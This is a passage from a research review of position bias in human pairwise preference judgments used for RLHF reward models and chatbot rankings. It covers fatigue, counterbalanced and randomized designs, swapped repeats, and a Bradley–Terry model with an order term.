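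Much research on fatigue measures this kind of noise. In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) analysed a long series of choices about protecting rare fish in an Irish lake system. Their model allowed groups of respondents to change in different ways between the early, middle and late choices. About two-thirds of respondents had stable preferences and were equally consistent throughout. Most of the others seemed to learn at the start and tire toward the end. These results suggest that an average across all raters could hide a large change in a minority. Campbell and colleagues did not examine position, so it is unknown whether the tired respondents in their study favoured one side.

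Noise can also make an existing bias more visible without strengthening it. For example, raters with an order parameter of 0.2 choose the first response about 52% of the time when the score gap is 2. If tiredness halves the influence of quality on their choices but does not change the order parameter, the rate rises to about 54%, because they now judge pairs with a clear winner as if the responses were closer in quality. A higher first-choice rate therefore does not by itself show that the order parameter has increased.

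### A test for response comparisons

An experiment could separate these possibilities by estimating the change in noise and the change in bias together:

$$P(\text{first chosen}) = \sigma(s_t\,d + \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 t)$$

Here *t* is the time since the rater began the session, and *d* is the first response's score minus the second's. The multiplier *sₜ* is how strongly quality influences the choice at time *t*, so it falls if raters become less careful. The bias at the start of the session is γ₀, and γ₁, the interaction between position and time, is how much the bias grows per hour. If tired raters only become noisier, *sₜ* falls and γ₁ is zero, but if they also increasingly favor the first response, γ₁ is positive.

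The scores behind *d* should come from other people's judgments of the same responses. Alternatively, raters could judge some pairs in both orders near the start of a session and other pairs in both orders near the end. The ratio of the two kinds of reversal gives the order parameter for each period, and both *d* and *sₜ* cancel out of it. Including pairs with an obvious winner in both periods can also reveal answers based only on position.

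Researchers should randomize which response comes first in each pair and the order in which each rater sees the pairs. Otherwise, if a batch happened to end with long or closely matched responses, their effect would look like fatigue. Researchers should also record the time since the rater's last break separately from the total number of comparisons the rater has done. Fatigue should ease after a break, while habits like those that experienced survey respondents seem to develop should not. Assigning breaks at random would make this comparison stronger.

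The time spent on each pair is also worth recording. *Exploring the Effects of Removing 'Too Fast' Responses and Respondents* (Greszki, Meyer and Schoen, 2015) found in nine online surveys that a person's tendency to rush varied considerably within a survey. A single position term per rater, like the one in Xu and colleagues' model, averages over such changes, so someone who rushes through the last 20 of 200 pairs may look almost normal overall.

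Raters who quit are a more serious problem. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and put blocks of questions in random order. Answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform. But fewer people finished when they were told the survey would take longer, so those who remain at the end of a long task may be unusually patient.

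In a hypothetical group of 100 raters who all work at the same speed, half choose the first response 50% of the time throughout. The other half start at 54% and would reach 60% by the third hour, but 40 of these 50 quit before then. The overall first-choice rate falls from 52% in the first hour to 51.7% in the third, even though no rater became less biased and half were becoming more biased.

Comparing each rater's late choices with the same rater's early ones avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show how raters who quit would have behaved if they had stayed. To reduce this problem, researchers could randomly assign shorter and longer sessions and pay a bonus for finishing, then report how many raters in each group quit and how biased those raters were before they left.

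An experiment of moderate size could detect a large effect of fatigue. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a rise from 52% to 58% with 80% power takes about 1,080 comparisons early in the session and as many late in it. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 in each period. Both figures assume that choices are independent, so a study in which each rater makes hundreds of choices would need more comparisons.

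Companies that already hold preference data could start testing for this effect without a new experiment. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit to test a related hypothesis, that raters under prolonged stress come to prefer emotionally validating responses. They have no data showing that this happens. They would use timestamps to reconstruct how long each session lasted and where the gaps were, then look for drift within sessions that remains after accounting for prompt topic, model version and changes to the raters' instructions. If no drift remained, their hypothesis would be less plausible. The same audit design would work for position bias.

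For position bias, the audit's outcome would be whether the rater chose the first response. The audit needs rater identities, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say are less reliably available than timestamps, and a record of the order each rater saw. Random order makes the analysis easier because the first response is then as likely as the second to be the better one throughout the session. Topics and model versions still matter because they can make late pairs closer in quality than early ones.

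The auditors would also learn far more from paid raters who work long shifts than from Chatbot Arena's visitors. By January 2024, those visitors had cast fewer than three votes each on average, so most of them had no time to get tired. With paid raters, the auditors should analyze the late part of each shift separately. If tired raters make a fifth of all choices and pick the first response 58% of the time instead of 52%, the rate for the whole dataset rises only to 53.2%.

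## What happens to reward models and rankings when the bias is left in?

If one system's responses always appear first, position bias makes that system look better or worse than it is, and collecting more data does not correct the error. If the order is random, the bias favours no system, but it still changes some individual choices. The effect of those choices on a reward model depends on whether the model scores each response alone or takes both as input together.

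### A fixed order looks like a difference in quality

Suppose two systems are equally good, raters choose the first response 52.5% of the time, and system A always appears first. A then wins 52.5% of the comparisons and gets the higher Bradley–Terry score. Leaderboards often express such scores in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A's lead is

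$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.525}{0.475} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

More comparisons only make this false lead look more certain. After 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 39 points, which includes zero. After 10,000, it runs from about 11 to 24, and A seems clearly better. If the bias is a constant shift in the log-odds, A gains the same 17 points however good its opponent is, so it would still rank ahead if it were really 10 points worse.

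An uneven order distorts the ranking less than a fixed one. If A appears first in 60% of the comparisons, it wins 50.5% of them and leads by about 3.5 points.

With more than two systems, a fixed order can produce a false ranking of all of them. Suppose a program compares five equally good systems in pairs and always shows the one higher on a list first, as may have happened in the data of Mikhailov and colleagues. Systems higher on the list would appear first more often, so the fitted scores would follow the list's order, with about 7 points between neighbors and 28 between first and last.

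The same thing can happen inside a preference dataset when the two responses come from different models or sampling methods. A reward model is given the text of the responses but not their positions. If the responses shown first also tend to be shorter, their extra wins train the reward model to score short responses higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that training a language model against those scores can then amplify the flaw.

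Methods for cleaning preference data may not catch errors caused by a fixed presentation order. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, train reward models while leaving out labels that conflict with the labels of similar responses. Errors from a fixed order don't conflict in this way, because they all favour the same kind of text. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle when errors look like a real pattern.

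### A random order turns the bias into label errors

Random order breaks the link between position and any particular system or style. A reward model that scores each response alone then can't represent position, because swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the score difference (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). If the model gives X a 70% chance of beating Y, it gives Y a 30% chance of beating X, whichever was on the left. It must give two identical responses 50% each, so it can't reproduce a first-choice rate of 52.5%. The bias can affect the model only through the labels "chosen" and "rejected".

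Extra parameters can let a reward model learn position bias. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) predict the strength of a preference by dividing the range of score differences into intervals. One version learns separate cut-offs for preferences in each direction. If the data list the responses in the order raters saw them, those cut-offs could capture a bias toward one position. The version with symmetric cut-offs usually did better on benchmarks, but the benchmarks don't test for position bias.

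The share of labels that position changes depends on the size and type of the bias. A shift that makes raters choose the first response in 52.5% of evenly matched pairs changes about 2.5% of those pairs' labels, and a shift that raises the rate to 55% changes about 5%. Neither label is really wrong when two responses are equally good. When one is better by a score gap of 2, the smaller shift changes only about 1% of labels, and about half of those changes favour the better response because it came first.

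Position-only answers do more harm. Under random order, half of them favor the worse response, even when the difference is obvious. If they make up 10% of the data, about 5% of all labels on such obvious pairs are wrong for this reason.

These errors are less of a problem for rankings than for reward models. Sun and colleagues note that models in Chatbot Arena each appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, whereas a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one. Errors in an arena can therefore average out over many votes on the same model, but in reward model training they have to average out over different responses with similar features.

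### Models that read both responses

Pairwise reward models take the prompt and both responses, in order, and predict which response raters prefer. Because position is part of their input, they can learn to favor one position. If raters choose the first of two equal responses 52.5% of the time, and the training text keeps the order they saw, the most accurate prediction for an equal pair is 52.5% for the first. Randomizing the order shown to raters does not prevent this, because it balances which responses come first but raters still pick the first one more often.

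Shuffling the responses again before training prevents a pairwise reward model from learning the raters' position bias, but any choices that raters made because of position remain in the data as label errors. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system for conversational characters that uses both a pairwise reward model and one that scores each response alone. The developers randomize the position of the preferred response in the pairwise model's input. They guide training with the model that scores responses alone and use both models for evaluation.

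Wang and colleagues trained a pairwise model on every pair in both orders, doubling the training data by swapping Response 1 and Response 2 and changing the label to match. The model writes a comparison of the two responses and then names the better one. They tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must identify the better of two responses.

| RewardBench category | Without flipping | With flipping |
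|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| Chat-Hard (good against great responses) | 76.1 | 82.2 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.0 | 84.9 |
| Overall | 86.8 | 88.1 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that flipping helped by reducing the effects of position bias, since Response 2 won somewhat more often in their data. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence about bias in the raters, because flipping removes the surplus for Response 2 whether raters or uneven placement of the models caused it. Flipping also doubles the number of training examples. The overall gain from flipping was 1.3 points, less than the gain from leaving out the written explanations and training only on the winner's label, which raised the score from 88.1 to 90.0.

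Flipping a random half of the pairs, without adding any, would show whether the extra examples were responsible. To isolate the raters' contribution, the team would also need pairs that raters had seen in random order. Flipping makes no difference to a reward model that scores each response separately, because the chosen response stays the same. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model of this kind scored 91.5 on the same benchmark, higher than any of the pairwise versions. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging two responses together is harder.

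A pairwise model can also have a position bias that did not come from raters. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) traces this bias to the pretrained model, and counters it by putting both orders of each pair in the same training batch and encouraging consistent answers. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a pairwise model favoured the later response after its initial fine-tuning, then moved toward choosing each position equally often during reinforcement learning.

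Position bias in reward models can be far larger than the bias in published counts of human comparisons of language model answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the responses moved one model's score on an instruction-following test between 75.8 and 29.6. A model trained with randomised response order remained stable. Position bias in a finished reward model is therefore poor evidence that the people who supplied its data shared that bias.

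### Raters can defend a choice they did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that asking raters to explain their choices would reveal which ones position decided. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses, shown side by side in random positions. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked the participant to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the response the participant had not chosen, under a heading that identified it as their selection.

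Participants pointed out the switch in 18 of the 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did. In 42 trials, the reasons they gave matched the response they had rejected. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

The 9% probably understates how many people noticed something. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the participant explicitly said the response was not their choice, but 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. In 69 trials, the reasons participants gave matched the response they had originally chosen. The page also showed no label and no second response, so participants had to rely on memory.

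This experiment shows that a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the content decided the choice. It did not measure position bias, and it does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since annotation platforms don't normally switch responses. Wu also describes an older experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that did involve position. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Raters who write a reason for every choice could be just as unaware of position's influence.

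### How much label error is too much?

Wu's other experiments roughly indicate how much damage the bias does. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and then trained reward models on the data. Afsharrad and colleagues instead replaced a share of the HelpSteer2 labels with random ones, which is close to the effect of people choosing by position alone when the order is random. They drew each new label from seven levels, three of which favour the response that the original label did not, so replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11%.

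The table groups results with similar shares of reversed labels and gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first column of results is for the smaller of Wu's two models. RM-Bench is another benchmark for reward models.

| Labels reversed | Swapped labels, held-out pairs | Random labels, RewardBench | Random labels, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11% | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.1 |
| 20–21% | −2.5 | −8.6 | −2.5 |
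| 30–32% | −4.5 | −12.1 | −5.7 |

Position bias would reverse fewer labels than in even the first row, at most about 5% if the first response is chosen 55% of the time. If the loss is roughly proportional, Wu's results suggest a drop of less than half a point. The RewardBench results suggest a larger drop, but Afsharrad and colleagues trained with a single random seed, and their scores also vary for other reasons. When they shifted labels by one level instead of randomising them, shifting 75% of labels gave a score of 80.8 and shifting all of them gave 84.6. A difference of 3.9 points could therefore be partly due to chance.

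Wu emphasises another measure, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, which halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. But this is partly expected, because a reward model should learn a smaller gap from noisier data. If raters prefer a response 90% of the time and a tenth of the labels are then reversed, that response wins 82% of the time. The matching score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but the same response stays ahead.

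Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when a reward model's choices change. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, although accuracy had fallen by less than a point. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, the selected responses were no better than randomly chosen ones, but the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

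Position errors are small compared with the other errors in some datasets. Pan and colleagues used software to find labels that were likely to be wrong, and it flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, and 39% of HH-RLHF. These are estimates of the error rates, since the software can also flag unusual but honest preferences. Position errors of a few percent would matter more in HelpSteer, where they could make up a large share of all errors.

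Which labels are wrong may matter more than how many. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that reversals depend on the content of a pair and are not equally likely for every pair. Position bias fits this description because it mostly changes the labels of close pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. In their analysis, random reversals do little harm when good and bad responses are easy to separate and there is enough data, but training needs many more examples when the responses overlap.

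Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two separate tests. Reversing the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the reward signal intact, while reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. The second result exaggerates the danger from position bias because Wu reversed every label in the closest group, which taught the model the opposite of what raters preferred. When the order of responses is random, position bias only moves raters' choices closer to an even split.

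A simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is more like that situation. Its labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, which makes most of its errors on close pairs, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The reward models still improved nearly as theory predicts for clean data, though the fit was looser.

If presentation order is random and there is plenty of data, position errors of the size considered here should do little harm to a reward model that scores each response alone. The risk is greater in a small, specialised dataset where most pairs are close in quality and the few raters favour the same position. Researchers could measure the harm by simulating choices between responses with known scores, using an order parameter of 0.1 or 0.2, and training one reward model on fixed-order choices and another on random-order choices.

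## How do random order, counterbalancing and swapped repeats cancel the bias?

Random order and counterbalancing stop position bias from helping one system more than another, and they require no extra labels. Raters still choose by position as often as before, so win rates are somewhat closer to 50% than they would be without the bias. Swapped repeats each require an extra label, but they let researchers see which raters and which pairs the order affects.

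The schedules below compare systems A and B on four prompts with two raters. "AB" means that A's response comes first.

| Design | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 AB, 2 AB | 3 BA, 4 AB | 4 |
| Exact balance within the pair of systems | 1 AB, 2 AB | 3 BA, 4 BA | 4 |
| Exact balance within each rater | 1 AB, 2 BA | 3 BA, 4 AB | 4 |
| Both orders, different raters | 1 AB, 2 BA, 3 AB, 4 BA | 1 BA, 2 AB, 3 BA, 4 AB | 8 |
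| Swapped repeats, same rater | 1 AB, 2 BA, later 1 BA, 2 AB | 3 BA, 4 AB, later 3 AB, 4 BA | 8 |

### A coin toss for every comparison

With random order, a program picks which response comes first in each comparison, with equal odds for both. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), a study of how to choose prompts for human evaluation, gives the usual reason, which is that a consistent preference for one position then cannot favour one model. *Tracing How Annotators Think* randomised the sides in every trial and also shuffled the ten pairs that each participant saw. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, randomised each model's position independently for each pair.

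A separate toss for each comparison makes a lopsided split less likely. If a single toss fixed the order for a rater's whole session, a project with ten raters would have only ten tosses, and about a third of the time at least seven raters would see the same system first.

Separate tosses also leave some imbalance. In 100 comparisons, A will usually come first between 40 and 60 times. If it comes first 60 times, and raters choose the first of two equally good responses 55% of the time, A will win 51 comparisons on average instead of 50. The ordinary confidence interval for a win rate already allows for this imbalance, because the toss contributes to the randomness of each result.

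If the program records the order, the first-choice rate can be calculated for the whole dataset without collecting more data. Other reliability checks can't replace this measure. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, randomised the order and then repeatedly split the human choices into random halves. The two halves agreed on which ad placements people preferred, with a reliability of about 0.97. They would have agreed just as well if one placement had always come first, because both halves would have contained the same bias.

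### Exact balance, and where it has to hold

To balance a pair of systems exactly, a program puts A first in half of their comparisons and B first in the other half, then shuffles the list. This removes the chance imbalance that random order can leave, but the gain is small when the bias is small. If two systems are equally good and raters choose the first response 55% of the time, exact balance improves precision as much as collecting about 1% more comparisons. If they chose it 88% of the time, exact balance would help more than doubling the number of comparisons.

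Balancing the order over a whole dataset can also fail to cancel the bias. In the second schedule above, each system comes first twice, but Rater 1 always sees A first and Rater 2 always sees B first. Suppose the systems are equally good, Rater 1 picks the first response 60% of the time and Rater 2 ignores position. A then wins 60% of Rater 1's comparisons and 50% of Rater 2's, or 55% overall.

The same thing can happen within a session. Suppose tiredness raises the first-choice rate from 52% in the early comparisons to 58% in the late ones. If A comes first in the early comparisons and B comes first in the late ones, A wins 52% of the early comparisons and 42% of the late ones, so it loses 47 to 53 overall to a system that is no better. A program can prevent both problems by dividing each rater's list into blocks of four, with two comparisons in each order, and shuffling within the blocks.

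Presentation order also needs to be balanced within each subject category. In HelpSteer3-Preference, preferences leaned toward one response position for code and toward the other for the remaining categories. Counting how often each model came first in each category would help Wang and colleagues find out why.

With more than two systems, balancing one rater's list takes some planning. The psychologist R. T. Ross published tables for this purpose in 1934, and Cloete, Cloete and von Gadow, in *An algorithm for presenting pairs in optimum orders*, turned them into a computer procedure. For five items, lettered P to T here, the procedure produces ten pairs in this order, with the left item named first:

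PQ, TR, SP, RQ, ST, PR, QS, TP, RS, QT

Every item appears twice on the left and twice on the right, and none appears in two pairs in a row. If the five were equally good, a rater who favoured the left would still give each one two wins out of four on average. But each pair occurs in only one order. P is always to the left of Q, so the direct result between them remains biased. Giving a second rater the same list with left and right swapped solves this. It also helps when the number of items is even, because each item then has an odd number of opponents and cannot appear equally often on both sides for a single rater.

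Researchers sometimes want to know which features of a response people like, such as length or the use of headings, instead of which system is best. In *Optimal design of paired comparison experiments*, Goos and Großmann consider a systematic order better than a random one for this purpose. The researcher gives each feature a numerical code, subtracts the second response's code from the first's in every pair, and arranges the pairs so that these differences add up to zero. Long responses, for example, then come first as often as second, so a constant advantage for the first position no longer affects the estimated effect of length. When people choose between two responses, this strictly holds only if every pair is evenly matched, so with real responses it holds only approximately.

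### Both orders of the same pair

Many projects already collect several labels per pair, so they can show half the raters the opposite order at no extra cost. An even number of raters works best. Suppose three raters judge two equally good responses, X and Y, and each picks the one shown first 55% of the time. If all three see X first, X wins the majority vote 57.5% of the time. If one of them sees Y first, X still wins 52.5% of the time. With four raters, two seeing each order, neither response has an advantage.

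Comparing X's win rate when it is shown first and when it is shown second gives the average effect of position but cannot identify which raters are biased. To identify them, a team needs to measure how often each rater picks the first response over many randomly ordered pairs, or show the same rater the same pairs again in the opposite order.

In PARIKSHA, the evaluation in Indian languages, about 1,970 of the 21,690 comparisons repeated others with the two responses swapped. Three people judged each one, at ten rupees and about five minutes per judgment, so the repeats cost roughly 59,000 rupees and took nearly 500 hours. The majority verdict stayed the same for more than 90% of the repeats on average, and Watts and colleagues conclude that position bias was very low.

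Consistency above 90% means that raters chose the first response between 45% and 55% of the time, counting a tie as half a choice for each position. However, the models varied widely in quality, and even biased raters seldom change their verdict when one response is clearly better. The totals for the two positions are better evidence because each model appeared equally often as Response A and Response B. Watts and colleagues saw no particular lean toward either position.

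### What balance leaves behind

Suppose A's response is better by a score gap of *d*, and coming first adds γ to the log-odds of being chosen. A wins with probability σ(*d* + γ) when it comes first and σ(*d* − γ) when it comes second. In balanced data, its win rate is the average of the two:

$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+\gamma)+\sigma(d-\gamma)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\sinh d}{2\,(\cosh d + \cosh \gamma)}$$

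Here sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. When A is better, sinh *d* is positive, so A's win rate stays above 50% for any γ. But cosh γ grows as γ moves away from zero in either direction, which brings the win rate closer to 50%.

| Win rate without bias | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55.0% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| 70% | 69.8% | 69.0% | 66.3% | 59.3% |
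| 90% | 89.9% | 89.1% | 86.4% | 76.7% |

A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. When a 70% win rate shrinks to 69.0%, a team needs about 11% more comparisons to tell it from an even split. When it shrinks to 59.3%, the team needs nearly five times as many as at 70%.

Position-only answers do more damage for the same first-choice rate. If they make up a share λ of the data, half of them go to each system under balance, whichever position they favour. A win rate of *p* becomes

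$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-\lambda)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A λ of 0.1 lowers a 90% win rate to 86%, whereas a γ of 0.2 hardly changes it. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of AI systems choosing between human-written and AI-written descriptions. If a system picks whatever comes first 80% of the time, and picks the AI-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, it picks the AI-written text only 58% of the time overall when the order is balanced.

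In *Position Bias in Multiple-Choice Questions* (1984), Blunch argued that rotating the answer options in a survey does not eliminate position bias and may not reveal it. In Blunch's view, the bias rules out the usual estimates of people's preferences and often matters much more than sampling error.

Balancing the order leaves individual choices as biased as before, and someone who counts wins by system but not by position will not notice. The remaining bias also makes the usual estimates of the score gap too small. If it lowers a win rate from 70% to 69.0%, the estimated gap is 0.80 instead of 0.85. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but not this one-point loss. With 1,000 comparisons, the loss is well within the margin of error of about 2.8 points, but with 10,000 it exceeds the margin of 0.9 points.

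Balancing the order is meant only to avoid naming the wrong winner, and under this model it does so for any γ. The remaining error is often small. Hunt notes that rotation neutralises the order effect without eliminating it. In his illustration, 73% of people choose Pepsi over Coke when they taste Pepsi first, and 41% do when they taste it second. These figures imply a large bias, with a γ of about 0.68, but their average is 57%, and Pepsi's share without the bias would be about 58%.

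Pairs are also easier to balance than longer lists, because two responses have only two orders. Three responses have six, and simple rotation uses only three: ABC, BCA and CAB. B comes directly after A in two of these, but A never comes directly after B. If a strong response makes the next one look worse, rotation will not cancel the effect.

Blunch's objection matters more when researchers compare the sizes of leads. Suppose that, without bias, A beats C in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 65%. If A's comparisons involve long answers with a γ of 2, and B's involve short ones with no bias, the balanced results are 59.3% and 65%. A and B both still correctly beat C, but B now appears better than A.

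### Repeating a pair without the rater noticing

A swapped repeat works best if the rater judges the pair afresh. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) describes a way to hide repeats. The researchers mixed a few repeated submissions into later batches and told graders, as a cover story, that the collection might contain duplicates because students had done the original assignment in pairs. They kept the number of repeats low so that graders would not realise the repeats were deliberate.

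*SimVerb-3500* (2016), a dataset of similarity ratings for verbs, gave each participant 79 items, nine of which were duplicates, and asked participants to give duplicates the same rating. This may catch careless raters, but it would be a poor way to measure position bias because it encourages raters to recall their first answer and copy it.

It is unclear how much raters remember without such encouragement. Wu's participants often failed to notice that a page showed them the response they had just rejected, so a gap of several dozen pairs might be enough for raters to forget a pair. A longer gap makes remembering less likely, but fewer raters may come back. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they know about a user, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The changes may all have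 had causes other than position.

Repeating the pairs in a later session the same week may be a good compromise. Half of the repeated pairs should appear first in the order AB and half in the order BA, so that any change in the rater between sessions affects both systems equally.

The precision of the γ estimate depends on the number of repeats, not on their share of the dataset. Its standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of reversals. The table assumes three reversals in every ten repeats.

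| Swapped repeats | Expected reversals | 95% margin for γ | 95% margin for the first-choice rate on even pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | ±0.36 | ±9 points |
| 500 | 150 | ±0.16 | ±4 points |
| 2,000 | 600 | ±0.08 | ±2 points |

Repeating 10% of the pairs, as Watts and colleagues did, is therefore plenty for a dataset of 20,000 comparisons but too little for one of 1,000. Even 100 repeats from a single rater will reveal only a strong position bias.

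Swapped repeats need fewer labels because the quality difference between the two responses cancels. For pairs this close, judging 1,000 pairs twice (2,000 labels) measures the average γ about as precisely as 3,300 single comparisons in random order. A large project will have those single comparisons anyway, and each covers a new pair, so repeats are most useful in small datasets and for checking individual raters.

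Showing a pair a third time can separate position bias from ordinary inconsistency. In a switchback design, a person tries product A, then B, then A again, or B, then A, then B. Keith, Pettijohn and Keith (2009) recommend it in *Discrimination tests* for product tests where researchers expect both order effects and unreliable respondents, because it measures both. A rater could similarly see a pair in the orders AB, BA and AB. Differences between the first and third judgments would show how inconsistent the rater is when the order stays the same. This takes three labels per pair, so it suits a small audit better than a whole dataset. *Measuring Simple Preferences* gives a method for comparing the efficiency of such formats, including one in which people judge the same two products four times.

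The raters in *PriorProof* (2026), a study of novelty in mathematical proofs, judged 12 pairs three times each. A rater's consistency score was the number of their 36 choices that matched their own majority choice for the pair. The lowest possible score is 24, and someone choosing at random would average 27. Three raters scored 35, 35 and 33. If every pair appeared in both orders, a rater who always picked the first proof would score 24, which is worse than random. The researchers excluded a fourth rater, who had spent a median of about seven seconds on material meant to take at least 90. They devised the consistency measure after seeing the results, so it is less convincing than one set in advance.

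### What to do with a reversal

When a rater's two verdicts conflict, the team can count the pair as a tie, drop it, keep both labels or ask another rater. Market researchers have long faced the same choice. Moody, of Burke Marketing Research, describes a test in which 250 people compare two products twice; 97 choose A both times, 73 choose B both times and 80 switch. Moody recommends dropping the switchers, which raises the test statistic from about 1.5 for the first tasting alone to 1.83, significant at the 90% level. Across 119 such tests, this method found 13 significant differences that a simpler analysis would have missed.

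The improvement comes from the second tasting, not from dropping the people who switched. Suppose each person scores +1 for choosing A twice, −1 for choosing B twice and 0 for switching. The total is 24, with a standard error of about 13 if there is no real preference, whether or not the switchers are included. Testing 500 people once would have given a stronger result than testing 250 people twice. Finding another taster may cost more than serving a second sample, but rating a new pair of responses takes about as long as rating a repeated one. New pairs are therefore a better use of the money if the only aim is to find the better system.

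Moody also doubles the 80 switchers to estimate that 160 people could not tell the products apart, assuming that an equal number were consistent by luck. That calculation would not work for swapped repeats, because a rater who always picks the first response switches to the other response every time the order is swapped and is never consistent by luck.

Dropping reversals does not change which of two systems wins, but it exaggerates the lead. When a pair appears once in each order, the odds that A wins twice rather than B are

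$$\frac{P(\text{A wins twice})}{P(\text{B wins twice})} = e^{d+\gamma}\,e^{d-\gamma} = e^{2d}$$

If a team keeps only the pairs where the rater picks the same response in both orders, the position effect γ cancels completely, but the score gap doubles. The team could correct this by halving the gap, provided γ is constant and the two choices are independent.

The next table shows the better response's win rate under each rule, for a fairly close pair and a clear one, when raters are inconsistent but have no position bias.

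| Rule | Pair with a 70% win rate | Pair with a 90% win rate | Extra labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as a tie worth half a win | 70% | 90% | None |
| Keep both labels | 70% | 90% | None |
| Drop | 84%, with 58% of pairs left | 99%, with 82% of pairs left | None |
| Ask another rater | 78% | 97% | 0.42 or 0.18 |

Dropping inconsistent pairs removes 42% of the close pairs but only 18% of the clear ones, so the remaining pairs are easier to judge, on average, than the original set. The same pattern appears in the AI-judged comparisons of research proposals, where Wang and colleagues excluded every pair in which the winner changed with the order or either order produced a tie. This removed 72 of the 200 pairs between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were close in quality, but only 16 of the 200 between GPT-5.2 and the much weaker DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in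 70% of the remaining pairs. Counting the 72 excluded pairs as ties would have lowered its win rate to 63%. The ranking of the four models was the same under either rule.

A reward model trained only on pairs where people repeated their choice would have few close pairs to learn from. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their choice in 74% of the pairs where they had found one response much better and 59% of those where they had found it slightly better. With only 75 pairs, that difference could be chance. The researchers still used only the strong preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 preferences. Its accuracy of 72.8% therefore applies only to pairs where people had a strong preference, and would probably be lower on the full set.

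For rankings, counting a reversal as half a win for each side is the simplest rule and loses no pairs. For training, calling it a tie may amount to dropping it, since some teams exclude ties from the training data. Keeping both labels avoids this and pushes the reward model to give the two responses similar scores. Another rater is worth adding when a pair needs a definite winner, as in a test set. That rater should also see the responses in random order.

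Raters can be dropped without losing the pairs they judged. *SIPO* discarded the work of annotators who chose the same side almost every time and, when it caught the problem early, gave their pairs to others in the group, which kept the difficult pairs in the data. Removing people just for being inconsistent is riskier. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the less consistent raters of harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and they do not know whether the filtered data would train a better reward model. They also note that widely used preference datasets seldom contain repeated items, and suggest that even a small repeated subset would help show how reliable the choices are.

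## Can a statistical model remove the bias after the data are collected?

A statistical model can remove an average position bias from the scores, but only if the data record which response each rater saw first and the order varied. The correction works even when one system came first more often. It is less reliable when the bias differs between raters or between kinds of response.

### One extra term

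Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives their formula in terms of odds. Each system has a positive strength π, and the chance that system *i* beats system *j* when *i* appears first is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{g\,\pi_i}{g\,\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Appearing first multiplies the odds of winning by *g*. If two systems are equally strong and *g* is 1.2, the first has odds of 1.2 to 1, or a 54.5% chance. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With *s* = ln π and γ = ln *g*, the log-odds that *i* wins are

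$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = s_i - s_j + \gamma$$

When *i* appears second, γ is subtracted instead of added. This γ is the order parameter of the shift account.

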